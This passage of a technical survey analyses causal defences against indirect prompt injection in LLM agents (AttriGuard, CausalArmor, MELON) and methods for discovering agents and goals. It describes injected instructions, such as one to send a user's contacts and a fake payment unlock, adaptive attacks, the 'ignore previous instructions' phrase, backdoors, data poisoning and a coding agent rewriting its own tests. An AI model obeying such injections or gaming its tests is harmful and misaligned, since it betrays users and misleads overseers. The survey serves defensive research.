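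Their measurements show the same weakness in a trained filter called PromptGuard. With the filter in place on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) was 1.4% when the injected text gave the familiar order to ignore previous instructions, and 19.8% when it posed as an important message from the user. Without any defence, the rates were 1.5% and 33.0%, so the filter had almost nothing to do with the low rate for the familiar order.

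AttriGuard instead tests why the agent proposed a tool call. An injection has to change what the agent does, however it is worded, so a test for that change should also work on new wordings. AttriGuard rejects the simpler option of asking the agent for its reasons, because a hijacked agent may invent a justification. It also advises against relying on judgements of whether a call looks reasonable, because an attacker can supply a reason that makes the call look necessary.

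### Where injected text enters

An agent works in a loop. At step *t* its context is

*H*ₜ = (*T*, *A*₁, …, *A*ₜ₋₁, *O*₁, …, *O*ₜ₋₁)

where *T* is the user's task, the *A*s are the agent's past actions and the *O*s are its observations. An action consists of any text the agent writes and any tool calls it makes. A tool call names a function, such as one that sends email, and gives its arguments, such as the recipient and the message. The surrounding software executes the calls and adds the results to the context as new observations. The loop ends when the agent makes no further call.

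This report adds a causal graph of the loop, with arrows into each action from the task, the earlier actions and the earlier observations. The attacker controls only part of the observations. That is often enough to redirect the agent, because the model receives the whole context as text and cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Some attacks need a tool that the task does not, such as a payment tool when the task is to summarise email. Others only change the arguments of a call that the task requires, for example so that the agent publishes the attacker's text instead of a summary. Restricting the agent's tools does not stop these attacks.

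### Control effect

Let *c* be a tool call that the agent proposes. Its *control effect* is

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of the call in the real context. *p*₀(*c*) is its probability in a reference context, where the observations still supply facts but no longer steer the agent. Suppose the agent sends a certain email with probability 0.9 in the real context. If the probability in the reference context is 0.8, the control effect is about 0.1, and the user's request is enough to explain the email. If it is 0.003, the control effect is about 5.7, and the agent is sending the email because outside text steered it.

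The reference context must not depend on the call that the defender is judging. To build a separate context for each call by deleting the text that made the call likely, the defender would first have to know which text that was, which is what the test is meant to find out. This procedure would also flag harmless calls. If a user asks the agent to email a hotel, the call depends on the address on the hotel's web page, and the agent would not make the call if the address were deleted.

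The defender therefore has to weaken the observations in general, before considering any particular call. He and colleagues define the observations' overall power to steer the agent as their *control potency*:

CP = Σ *P*(*C*) [log *P*(*C*) − log *P*₀(*C*)]

The sum covers every set *C* of tool calls that the agent might make next, and *P* and *P*₀ are the probabilities of each set in the real and reference contexts. Control potency is an average of the same log-difference over all these sets.

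AttriGuard checks whether the proposed call reappears when the agent runs on weakened observations. It calculates neither quantity because most commercial models do not provide the necessary probabilities.

### Replay, rewriting and survival

Each time the agent proposes tool calls, AttriGuard reruns the agent on a copy of the context in which a language model has rewritten the observations. This *shadow run* keeps the agent's past actions unchanged, so a difference in the next call comes mainly from the observations. If the agent started again from the beginning, small differences, such as looking up hotels before flights, would accumulate until the two runs differed for reasons unrelated to any attack. A drawback is that the past actions include any reasoning the agent wrote down. If the agent accepted an injected goal in its notes at an earlier step, those notes appear in both runs.

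The rewriting has three steps, each aimed at a different way in which text can steer an agent.

| Step | Example before | Example after |
|---|---|---|
| Turn computer-like structures into sentences | {"guests": 2, "city": "Rome"} | There are two guests and the city is Rome. |
| Turn commands and direct address into third-person reports | You must forward the file. | The text mentions forwarding the file. |
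| Weaken claims that one action requires another | The file will open only after a payment. | The text claims that a payment is relevant to the file. |

A defender can apply the first step alone, the first two, or all three. He and colleagues compared these options on GPT-4.1-mini with an attack that posed as a message from the user and listed the agent's tools. The attack succeeded 12.2% of the time with one step and never with two or three. Benign utility, the share of tasks that the agent completes when not under attack, was 76% with one step, 71% with two and 68% with three. They used two steps in most of their experiments.

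AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for checking. Letting the agent work from that text and skipping the comparison would take less computation. This also stopped every attack in this test, but utility fell to 62% because the rewriting sometimes loses details the agent needs.

To decide whether a call survives, AttriGuard compares it with the calls in the shadow run:

1. If the shadow run never calls the same function, block the call.
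2. If it calls the same function with the same arguments, apart from formatting, allow the call.
3. If the function matches but the arguments differ, ask a separate language model whether the call is still consistent with the user's task and the shadow run's version.

The last step allows small differences in the wording of a summary but should still reject a changed recipient. Requiring identical arguments would reduce utility from 71% to 65%. However, the judging model may also accept arguments that the shadow run did not use if the call looks like a logical step in the task. This reintroduces the judgement of plausibility that He and colleagues wanted to avoid, although the judge never reads the outside text directly. The judge is also instructed to treat whatever the shadow run does as safe, so it does not block an injection that still works after rewriting.

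### One harmless call and one injected call

He and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an agent that reads a web page, and the version here adds details to their sketch. A user asks the agent to read a page about a conference and save a summary in a notepad. The agent first proposes to fetch the page. It has not read any outside content yet, so the shadow run has the same context and proposes the same call, and the call goes ahead.

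If the page is harmless, the agent next proposes to save a three-sentence summary. AttriGuard rewrites the page, keeping the dates and places, and the shadow run proposes to save a slightly different summary. Both runs propose the same function with different arguments, so the judging model compares the two summaries and allows the call. The agent saves the summary it wrote from the original page.

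Suppose someone has added a sentence to the page telling the agent to send the user's contact list to an organiser before doing anything else. The agent proposes a message containing the contacts. In the rewritten page, the command has become a remark that the text mentions sending contacts to an organiser. The shadow run has the same task and past actions but no command to follow, so it proposes to save a summary. Because the shadow run contains no call that sends a message, AttriGuard blocks the agent's message without consulting the judge. The agent receives an empty result with a warning to keep to the user's task, and can then save the summary.

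### How well AttriGuard works

He and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and compared AttriGuard with 13 other defences. Their main benchmark was AgentDojo, which simulates office work, team chat, travel booking and banking. AttriGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0% against four static attacks, whose wording does not change in response to the defence. The only other defence to do so on both models in the main comparison was CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside text. On Gemini, the agent completed 38% of benign tasks with CaMeL and 67% with AttriGuard.

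The AttriGuard paper reports a loss of benign utility of about 3%, but this varied between models. Gemini completed 67% of tasks with AttriGuard and 58% without any defence, while Llama's completion rate fell from 60% to 54%. Llama's utility fell by about 20% on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls. Every legitimate call has to pass the test, and even if each has a 99% chance of passing, about one in six runs of 18 calls will lose at least one.

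AttriGuard uses about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent and takes about three times as long. On Gemini, the average time per task under attack rose from 11 to 32 seconds.

Static attacks are a weak test, as the results for adaptive attackers show. On 61 AgentDojo cases, He and colleagues gave an attacker who knew the defence in full up to 200 attempts per case. The results on Gemini were:

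| Defence | How it works | Static attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | a trained classifier checks incoming text | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | a language model deletes suspected injections | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON | re-runs the agent without the user's task | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | re-runs the agent on rewritten observations | 0% | 6.6% |

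On Llama, adaptive attacks succeeded in 9.8% of cases against AttriGuard and in 24.6% to 55.7% against the three other defenses tested on that model. When attackers were allowed 500 attempts on Gemini, their success rate against AttriGuard did not change, but their rate against MELON rose to 90.2%.

The 6.6% is four cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. Even the top of that range is well below the rivals' results, but AttriGuard's designers ran this test themselves. Every successful attack made the agent visit a particular website, which it might reasonably do while gathering information for the user.

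AttriGuard performed much worse on a supplementary benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Averaged over the four static attacks, 17% to 52% of attempts still succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 44% to 88% without a defence. On Llama the rate fell only from 44% to 38%. He et al. explain that this benchmark counts any use of some sensitive tools as a successful attack, even if the user asked for it. AttriGuard correctly allows calls that the user requested, but the published rates do not separate these from real failures.

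### Excluded cases

The AgentDojo figures exclude 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases. Some of the excluded attacks need no tool call, because the attacker only wants to change what the agent writes, as when hidden text in a research paper biases an automated review. AttriGuard checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop these attacks.

In the other excluded cases, the user lets untrusted text decide what the agent does. If a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list that anyone can edit, an attacker can add an item, and the agent will be following the user's request when it carries the item out.

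AttriGuard aims to cover partial delegation. Suppose the user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's author may legitimately determine which of the two receives the email. To have it sent to Carol, he would have to steer the agent beyond what the user asked, and AttriGuard should catch that. But he can have it sent to Bob without going beyond the user's request, by translating the page into another language.

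He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved AttriGuard is robust. The agent still reads untrusted text while planning, and the rewriting depends on a language model that may miss something. They also expect AttriGuard to have difficulty when the observations consist only of code, because the same formal structure can express both facts and commands.

### Comparing the user's influence with the text's

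AttriGuard repeats its test at every step that includes a tool call. To save time, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, check only privileged actions, such as sending a message or moving money, and clean outside text only when the check gives a warning. Their measure of influence is a *leave-one-out* comparison. For a proposed action *Y*, a context *C* and a part *X* of that context, it is

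Δ(*X*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

CausalArmor divides this by the number of tokens in *Y*, so that long and short calls are comparable. It computes the result for the user's request *U* and for each untrusted passage *S*, and flags a passage if

Δ(*S*) per token > Δ(*U*) per token − *τ*

With the default *τ* = 0, the check flags any passage that supports the action more than the user's request does. A higher *τ* makes it stricter.

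The made-up figures below are for two payment calls of 20 tokens each. In one, the user asked for the payment and the agent looked up the details on a web page. In the other, the page contained an injected instruction to pay.

| | log *P* with everything | log *P* without the request | log *P* without the page | Request's support per token | Page's support per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested payment | −4 | −44 | −14 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
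| Injected payment | −4 | −6 | −34 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

CausalArmor would flag the page only for the injected payment. The comparison with the user's request matters because the request's support may be low for innocent reasons, such as the agent being confused.

Deleting a passage is less precise than rewriting it because it removes facts along with commands. A value that the agent legitimately had to look up therefore counts as outside influence. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found that this can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

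Because many commercial models do not provide probabilities, CausalArmor computes them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. The scores therefore describe influence on the smaller model rather than on the agent. In tests with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor still stopped nearly all attacks when the substitute model had more than 12 billion parameters.

After flagging a passage, CausalArmor has a language model remove the instructions in it, hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, and asks the agent to choose its action again. Kim and colleagues show why the reasoning must be hidden too, using an example in which a user asks an agent to act on a landlord's notice about a rent increase. The notice also contains a fake message that a payment will unlock the full text. The defence removed the message, but the agent still made the payment because it had already noted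 that it needed to. When those notes were hidden, it went back to updating the rent. Across all the experiments, hiding the reasoning reduced the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

On AgentDojo, Kim and colleagues tested three models against three wordings of the injection. Between 2.3% and 32.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and at most 0.6% with CausalArmor. Benign tasks took 22% to 30% longer with the defence. Utility rose slightly on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell by six or seven percentage points on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, a larger loss than one would expect from a defence meant to spare harmless tasks. In DoomArena, a shopping benchmark, the attacker alters the product database and adapts to the conversation but not to the defence. CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate there from 88.87% to 3.65% on Gemini 3 Pro.

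Kim and colleagues also derive a bound on the chance that an agent takes any malicious action in *T* steps:

Pr(attack succeeds) ≤ *T* × *m* × exp(−(*β* + *γ*))

Here *m* is the number of malicious actions available, *β* is the agent's own preference, in log-probability, for the right action over any malicious one once the outside text is removed, and *γ* is the extra margin that the cleaned text gives the right action. Each malicious action then has probability at most exp(−(*β* + *γ*)) at each step, and summing over actions and steps gives the bound. With ten steps, five malicious actions and *β* + *γ* = 10, the chance is at most about 0.2%. With *β* + *γ* = 3, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The derivation assumes that both margins are positive, so it does not show that the cleaning works, and an attacker would try to make the cleaning fail.

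Leave-one-out comparison can also miss influence that several passages share. If two emails contain the same instruction, deleting either one leaves the other in place, so neither appears to have much influence. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker might spread influence thinly across passages, though they think this is hard to do in ordinary language. They suggest testing groups of passages. They describe their measure as operational and "not a full structural causal model".

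### Removing the user's task instead

MELON (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the defence that did worst against adaptive attackers on Gemini, uses the reverse of AttriGuard's test. It replaces the user's task with a neutral request, such as summarising the content, and runs the agent again. If the agent still proposes a similar tool call, MELON treats the outside text as the cause and stops the agent.

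In causal terms, MELON checks whether the outside text is sufficient for the call, while AttriGuard checks whether the instructions in that text are necessary for it. The two can give different results when, for example, a user asks the agent to reply to Alice and Alice's email also asks for a reply. The agent might write to Alice even without the user's request, so MELON could raise an alarm. It would also write to her if her email were only a neutral report, so AttriGuard should allow the call.

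On GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%, but benign utility fell from 80% to 68%. It raised false alarms on 9.3% of benign tasks. In all of these, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, a practice Zhu and colleagues regard as a real security risk. Of 66 attacks that escaped detection on three models, 73% succeeded through text alone. MELON also roughly doubles the cost of running the agent.

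Zhu and colleagues call the defence provable because errors become exponentially rarer as it combines more neutral requests. The inequality behind this result requires the separate runs to err independently, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same outside text each time.

A newer method, *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tracks influence over several steps. Each time a tool returns outside content, it re-runs the agent with that content cleaned and the user's request unchanged. It combines the results from neighbouring steps so that it can detect an instruction that takes effect gradually. If it finds one, the agent continues from the cleaned content. No attack succeeded in the paper's main AgentDojo tests on three models. The agents completed 76% of tasks under attack, and 2% to 5% of benign cases set off false alarms.

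### Interventions inside the model

All these tests change what the agent reads. Other researchers intervene on the model's internal parts. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of causality analysis for language model security, describe the model itself as a structural causal model in which each layer's values depend on earlier layers. They measure the influence of a part by its average causal effect:

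ACE = E[*y* | do(*x* = 1)] − E[*y* | do(*x* = 0)]

For example, *x* could record whether a neuron is active and *y* whether the model's answer is harmful. The survey covers interventions that replace a token in the prompt, switch off a neuron, skip a layer or alter the model's internal representation of the prompt. In experiments on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, refusals of harmful requests depended mostly on early and middle layers and on 1% to 2% of neurons.

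Such results can show which layers a refusal depends on, but not whether a user or an email prompted a payment. Replacing tokens is most similar to the tests on agents, because it also changes the input. But the survey applies it to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so there is no need to separate the user's words from anyone else's. Interventions on neurons and layers also require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack.

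Zhao and colleagues built detectors from token-, layer- and neuron-level analysis and scored them on a scale where 1 means no errors. On jailbreaks, the neuron-level detectors scored at least 0.977, compared with 0.712 to 0.923 for layers and 0.430 to 0.881 for tokens. When neuron-level detectors examine a prompt, they feed the model's internal values to trained classifiers without intervening on anything, so their success is evidence for reading a model's internal state rather than for causal testing. The token and layer detectors, which do intervene, were less accurate and much slower. Neuron-level detectors also scored 0.939 to 0.980 on backdoors planted by poisoned training data, but they had trained on prompts containing the triggers, which a defender would rarely have.

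### Which attacks these tests cover

Tests on an agent's inputs cover indirect prompt injection that works through tool calls, including attempts to make the agent send the user's private data to someone else. They do not cover injections that change only what the agent writes to the user. They also do not cover evasion of ordinary classifiers, or theft of a model through queries, where the attacker makes the requests.

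AttriGuard does not cover poisoning or reward tampering because it attributes every call either to the user's intent or to outside text, while the cause may lie in the model itself. The coding agent that rewrites its own tests is not following an injected instruction, so the same call would probably reappear in the shadow run, and AttriGuard would attribute it to the user. A backdoor that responds to a bug reporter's name could go undetected in the same way, because AttriGuard's rewriting preserves names.

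## Whether the graph shows the right agents

Like AttriGuard, the other approaches miss attacks when their graphs leave something out, even if the analysis is otherwise correct. The marketplace's graph had no arrow from the seller to the test buyers, and the people testing Anthropic's models believed there was no arrow from the models to outside systems.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues propose that analysts find out by experiment who is deciding what, instead of assuming it. Their plain-language summary, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), describes the results as "an extra layer of assurance" against modelling mistakes. They do not discuss attackers, so applying the method to spam, fraud or extortion goes beyond their work.

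### Agents as systems that adapt

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set other prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A spammer who adds "invoice" to his messages is also an agent, because he would switch words if the filter changed, whereas genuine mail about invoices may increase every April whatever filter is in place.

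An older proposal, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described compactly as the pursuit of a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that this depends only on what the system actually does, so a rock might count as an agent.

To test for adaptation, an experimenter has to change how actions affect the world. Kenton and colleagues do this by intervening on mechanism nodes, which form a second layer of the graph and hold each variable's rule or probabilities. In their main example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the left or right square and ice on the floor.

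| Variable | Its mechanism |
|---|---|
| *D*: the mouse's choice of left or right | the mouse's policy |
| *X*: the square where it ends up | the ice, which determines how often it moves as intended |
| *U*: whether it gets the cheese | how often the cheese is on each side |

The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenter can change either of the first two probabilities and let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials.

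| Moves as intended | Cheese on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese switches from right to left when the cheese moves, and also when the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If both change, it chooses right again.

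### From experiments to a graph

The procedure has three steps:

1. For each pair of variables, mechanisms included, hold everything else fixed and vary one of the two. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it.
2. Check which arrows between mechanisms are *terminal*. An arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is terminal if it passes two tests. The mechanism of *V* must still respond when *W* no longer affects anything downstream, and it must stop responding when *V* no longer affects anything downstream.
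3. Call a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent. All other variables are chance nodes.

Terminal arrows distinguish what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. The mouse's policy responds to the ice and to the location of the cheese. If the experimenter handed out cheese regardless of where the mouse ended up, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the ice. The arrow from the ice to the policy is therefore not terminal, and the mouse's position is only a means to an end. The arrow from the cheese's location to the policy passes both tests. Getting the cheese has no effects to cut off, and if the mouse's choices no longer moved it, it would have no reason to care where the cheese was. The procedure therefore labels *D* a decision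 and *U* a utility.

Another algorithm works in the opposite direction. It takes a game graph and derives which mechanisms should respond to which others. An analyst can then test these predictions.

For ten variables and ten mechanisms, each with only two possible values, the basic procedure could take about 100 million comparisons, because it checks every pair under every setting of the rest. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist but usually need stronger assumptions.

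### Two graphs that gave the wrong answer

Kenton and colleagues use mechanism nodes to correct an earlier analysis by Everitt and colleagues of a recommender that might push people towards extreme opinions because their clicks would then be easier to predict. The proposed remedy was to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In the resulting graph, a recommendation affects the user's later opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the reward, so the recommender seemed to have no instrumental control incentive over them.

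This conclusion depends on where the user model came from. Engineers commonly train such models on past clicks, which reflect how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people reacted differently, the trained model would predict different clicks, which would change the reward and the recommender's policy. The recommender adapts to the way its recommendations change people, and Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that it influences people in a goal-directed way. If the engineers built the user model in another way, the original conclusion may hold. The ordinary graph is the same whichever way the user model was built, so the analyst needs the mechanism nodes to distinguish the two systems. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when decision variables are the only ones whose mechanisms have incoming arrows.

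A similar mistake could occur with a language model trained against an automated grader. If the grader learned from human ratings, it may reward what sways raters as well as what deserves a high score, even if no rater sees the new answers. Anyone who could submit ratings would then influence the trained model in a way that the ordinary graph does not show.

The other mistake concerns *actor-critic* learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the reward for each one. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that estimate:

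actor: *Y* = *Q*(*A*)

critic: *W* = −(*R* − *Y*)²

*Q* is the critic's list of estimates, *A* is the action and *R* is the actual reward. If an analyst treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its surroundings, the action still affects the state of the world and the reward, but neither lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility that would create an instrumental control incentive. The system then appears to have no incentive to influence its own reward, which is plainly false of a system that learns to get reward. Kenton and colleagues credit this objection to Christiano, who raised it privately in 2019.

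Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents with different utilities. The critic adapts to changes in how actions affect the world, and the actor adapts to the critic. The incentive tests for a single decision-maker do not apply to this graph, and Kenton and colleagues leave a version for several agents to later work. A simpler graph that treats the whole system as one agent gives the right answer, so adding detail does not always make a graph safer.

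Criminals can divide their work in the same way. One person might sell estimates of which stolen cards a bank will accept, while others buy the estimates and choose which cards to use. The seller profits from being accurate and may not care how much the bank loses. A bank that modelled only the seller could conclude that nobody was trying to increase its losses.

### Attackers who hide, err or are unknown

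Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure returns the correct graph under five assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every intervention, so it must be able to learn of the change and adjust its policy. It must also break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Terminal arrows may enter only the mechanisms of decisions. Finally, each agent's decisions must lead to its own utilities, and the resulting groups of decisions and utilities must be separate from other agents' groups.

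An attacker who wants to stay hidden may not respond during an experiment. The spammer, for example, earns 4 for each message with "invoice" and loses 5.5 for each one with "meeting" once the filter stops treating that word as a sign of legitimate mail. To look like a source that does not adapt, he must keep using "meeting", which over a test of 1,000 messages leaves him 9,500 worse off than switching to "invoice". If the operator then leaves "invoice" alone, the spammer recovers the loss after 2,375 more messages. If he had switched at once, the operator might have blocked both words. Continuing to use "meeting" is therefore optimal over the whole contest, although it looks irrational within the test.

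The proof does not cover such behaviour. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which one agent's choice affects only the other agent's utility, and benefits the first agent only because the other takes its policy into account. Their procedure mislabels the first agent's decision and utility as chance nodes. A ransomware gang deciding whether to release the keys after a victim has paid fits this example. Releasing them earns nothing from that victim, but a reputation for doing so persuades later victims to pay. The procedure would label the gang's decision as a chance node.

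An attacker's response to the filter can be hard to detect if he often makes mistakes. Suppose a spammer picks the better of two words only 55% of the time. If a filter change reverses which word is better, his use of the originally better word falls only from 55% to 45%. An operator needs about 390 messages under each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Someone who changes words out of boredom may also look as if he is responding to the filter. The theorem excludes both cases by assuming optimal play and consistent tie-breaking.

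An unknown attacker's decision is probably missing from the list of variables. The procedure does not choose the variables, but its labels depend on which ones are included. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer built from it and the correctness of the reading. With all three in the graph, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and correctness as the utility. It labels the thermometer as the decision if the blueprint is left out, and as the utility if correctness is left out instead.

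A causal graph can help a defender detect an agent she has left out of it. If she omits the spammer but includes the words of incoming messages, the words will seem to respond to her filter as if they were a decision, so she knows that somebody is choosing them. She may not learn what the spammer wants, however, because she can change her filter but not what his customers pay him. Her interventions are limited in this way for every outside attacker, whether he hides, errs or is unknown.

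Agents that share a goal are also hard to separate. In a game where a human and a robot have the same utility, the procedure assigns all the decisions to one agent. It would probably do the same with two fraudsters who split the proceeds equally, which matters if the defender hopes to stop the fraud by arresting one of them.

### Frozen policies and conversations

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps working as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. Likewise, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts after training.

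Much malicious software does not adapt on its own. A worm's code, for example, does not change when a network owner patches the vulnerability it exploits, but the worm's author can write a new version. The decision node should therefore belong to the author. Likewise, for a model with a backdoor, the graph should include whoever poisoned the training data.

Language models are a harder case because their weights are usually fixed during use, but they can still change their behaviour within a conversation. A coding agent, for example, can try something else when editing the tests no longer raises its score. Its policy has adapted if "policy" means what the model will do on its next attempt, but not if it means the complete mapping from everything the model might read to everything it might do. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* favours the first reading. It applies the procedure to a *bandit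 algorithm*, which repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the payoffs, and finds a decision and a utility even though the learning rule stays the same. A language model that learns from results within a conversation should count as an agent for the same reason.

The underlying problem, according to MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, is that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. An analyst can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and the procedure finds an agent in one drawing but not the other.

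A model may also change its behaviour within a conversation because it is suggestible. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that interrupted an agent's reasoning about a grid and added one sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct, without changing the grid. In the 201 cases used for the main analysis, the agent always switched to the suggested move when its original choice had a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or above. An experimenter who only tells a model that its actions now have different effects could therefore mistake compliance with the statement for adaptation to the new effects.

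### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility than by guessing at random. Since a goal-directed system may be incompetent, they consider every level of competence *β*. For a single decision, the predicted probability of an option *d* is

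*π*_β(*d*) = exp(*β* × expected utility of *d*) / the sum of the same expression over all options

and the score is

the maximum over *β* of the average of [log *π*_β(*D*) − log(1/*n*)]

where *D* is the decision the system actually makes and *n* is the number of options. If a mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The spammer who picks the better word 55% of the time would score only 0.005. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success.

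The method needs no mechanism nodes, and the analyst can search over possible utilities if the goal is unknown. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a small simulated world with a cliff, where more random policies scored lower. The score for the true goal also fell as the goal became easier to reach, from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with the largest goal region, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that a system is pursuing it.

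For security, the main weakness is that the score describes behaviour only under the conditions of the test. A model with a backdoor may show no sign of the attacker's goal until someone triggers it. The score also depends on which variables the analyst measures. Computing it requires running different policies in the environment, and a defender can rarely do that in an attacker's environment. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean there is none.

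Looking inside the system might avoid some of these problems. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to recognise goal-directed models from their internal activity. But in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither behaviour nor internal states provide an objective measure. They ask, for instance, how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

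A defender can accept most of this, since she needs to predict how an attacker will respond, not establish what he truly wants. Another of their examples, in which two mice compete for cheese, is more troubling for her. One mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese. The other mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best response depends on which is true. An operator who sees a spammer keep using a blocked word faces the same uncertainty.

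An agent that reliably completes its task may still respond to things that its stated goal does not explain. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in grids where it had to fetch a key to open a door, and the agent succeeded every time. In other grids the key had no use but still influenced the agent's behaviour. The paper suggests that the model associates keys with progress in games. A graph whose only utility is reaching the goal would not show that someone could steer this agent by placing a key in the grid.

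### Poisoning the data behind the graph

Analysts who cannot experiment often have software infer the graph from existing data, which gives an attacker another target. Alsuwat and colleagues showed in 2018 and 2020 that someone could make the PC algorithm, a standard method, infer a wrong graph by adding false records to its data.

*Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can withhold records but cannot forge or alter them, perhaps because the sensors that produce them sign each one cryptographically. Suppose that of 100 payments, 40 are fraudulent ones from new accounts, 40 are honest ones from old accounts, 10 are fraudulent ones from old accounts, and 10 are honest ones from new accounts. If the attacker withholds 30 payments from each of the two large groups, every group is left with 10 genuine records, and fraud no longer seems related to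 the age of the account.

Their attack hides individual values instead of whole records, so that the visible data seem to come from a causal model without the targeted arrow. It also keeps that false model as close as possible to the real one, in case an auditor compares the learned model with independent data. In a simulation with three variables, the attack hid 27% of all values and removed the targeted arrow in every trial, while hiding the same amount at random never removed it.

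On real measurements of 11 variables in cells, the attack hid about 14% of the values. Against an algorithm designed for missing data, it removed the arrow in 70% to 95% of trials, depending on the algorithm's starting point. Hiding values at random removed it in 15% to 50% of trials. But in a simulation with six variables, a version of the attack that always worked against this algorithm succeeded only 5% of the time against a variant of PC.

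An attacker may be able to change the learned graph without hiding anything, by rescaling the variables. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* by attacking NOTEARS, a popular graph-learning method. In its standard form, NOTEARS tends to produce graphs in which variance increases along the arrows. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, which can be enough to reverse an arrow. When Seng and colleagues controlled the scale of every variable, all their attacks on three basic structures produced the graph they wanted. Some attacks still worked with partial control. Rescaling cannot make related variables independent, so it mainly changes the direction of arrows, but this can do harm if the defender uses the graph to choose features. For example, a marketplace might keep review scores as a feature, although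 sellers can fake them, because the graph wrongly shows them as a cause of good service rather than an effect.

Kenton and colleagues rely on experiments, so a change of units should not reverse the arrows in their graphs. But the attacker is a subject of those experiments, and the spammer who keeps using "meeting" in effect poisons the results.

### Which mistakes matter

Missing arrows seem to be more dangerous than superfluous ones. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a causal graph to work out how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Removing or reversing arrows made the method much less accurate, but adding false ones had little effect. Similarly, in the incentive tests, an extra arrow can create a path from a decision to a utility but cannot remove one, so it may cause a false alarm about an instrumental control incentive but cannot hide a real one. An analyst who is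 unsure whether an agent can affect a variable should therefore draw the arrow.

Some methods tolerate missing arrows. *CAFÉ* (2025) tests whether a model still depends on information it was supposed to forget. Its graph connected every variable to all later ones, and deleting a fifth of the arrows at random never hid an influence, because other routes remained. But an attacker would not choose arrows at random, and the arrow from a model to the internet may be the only route.

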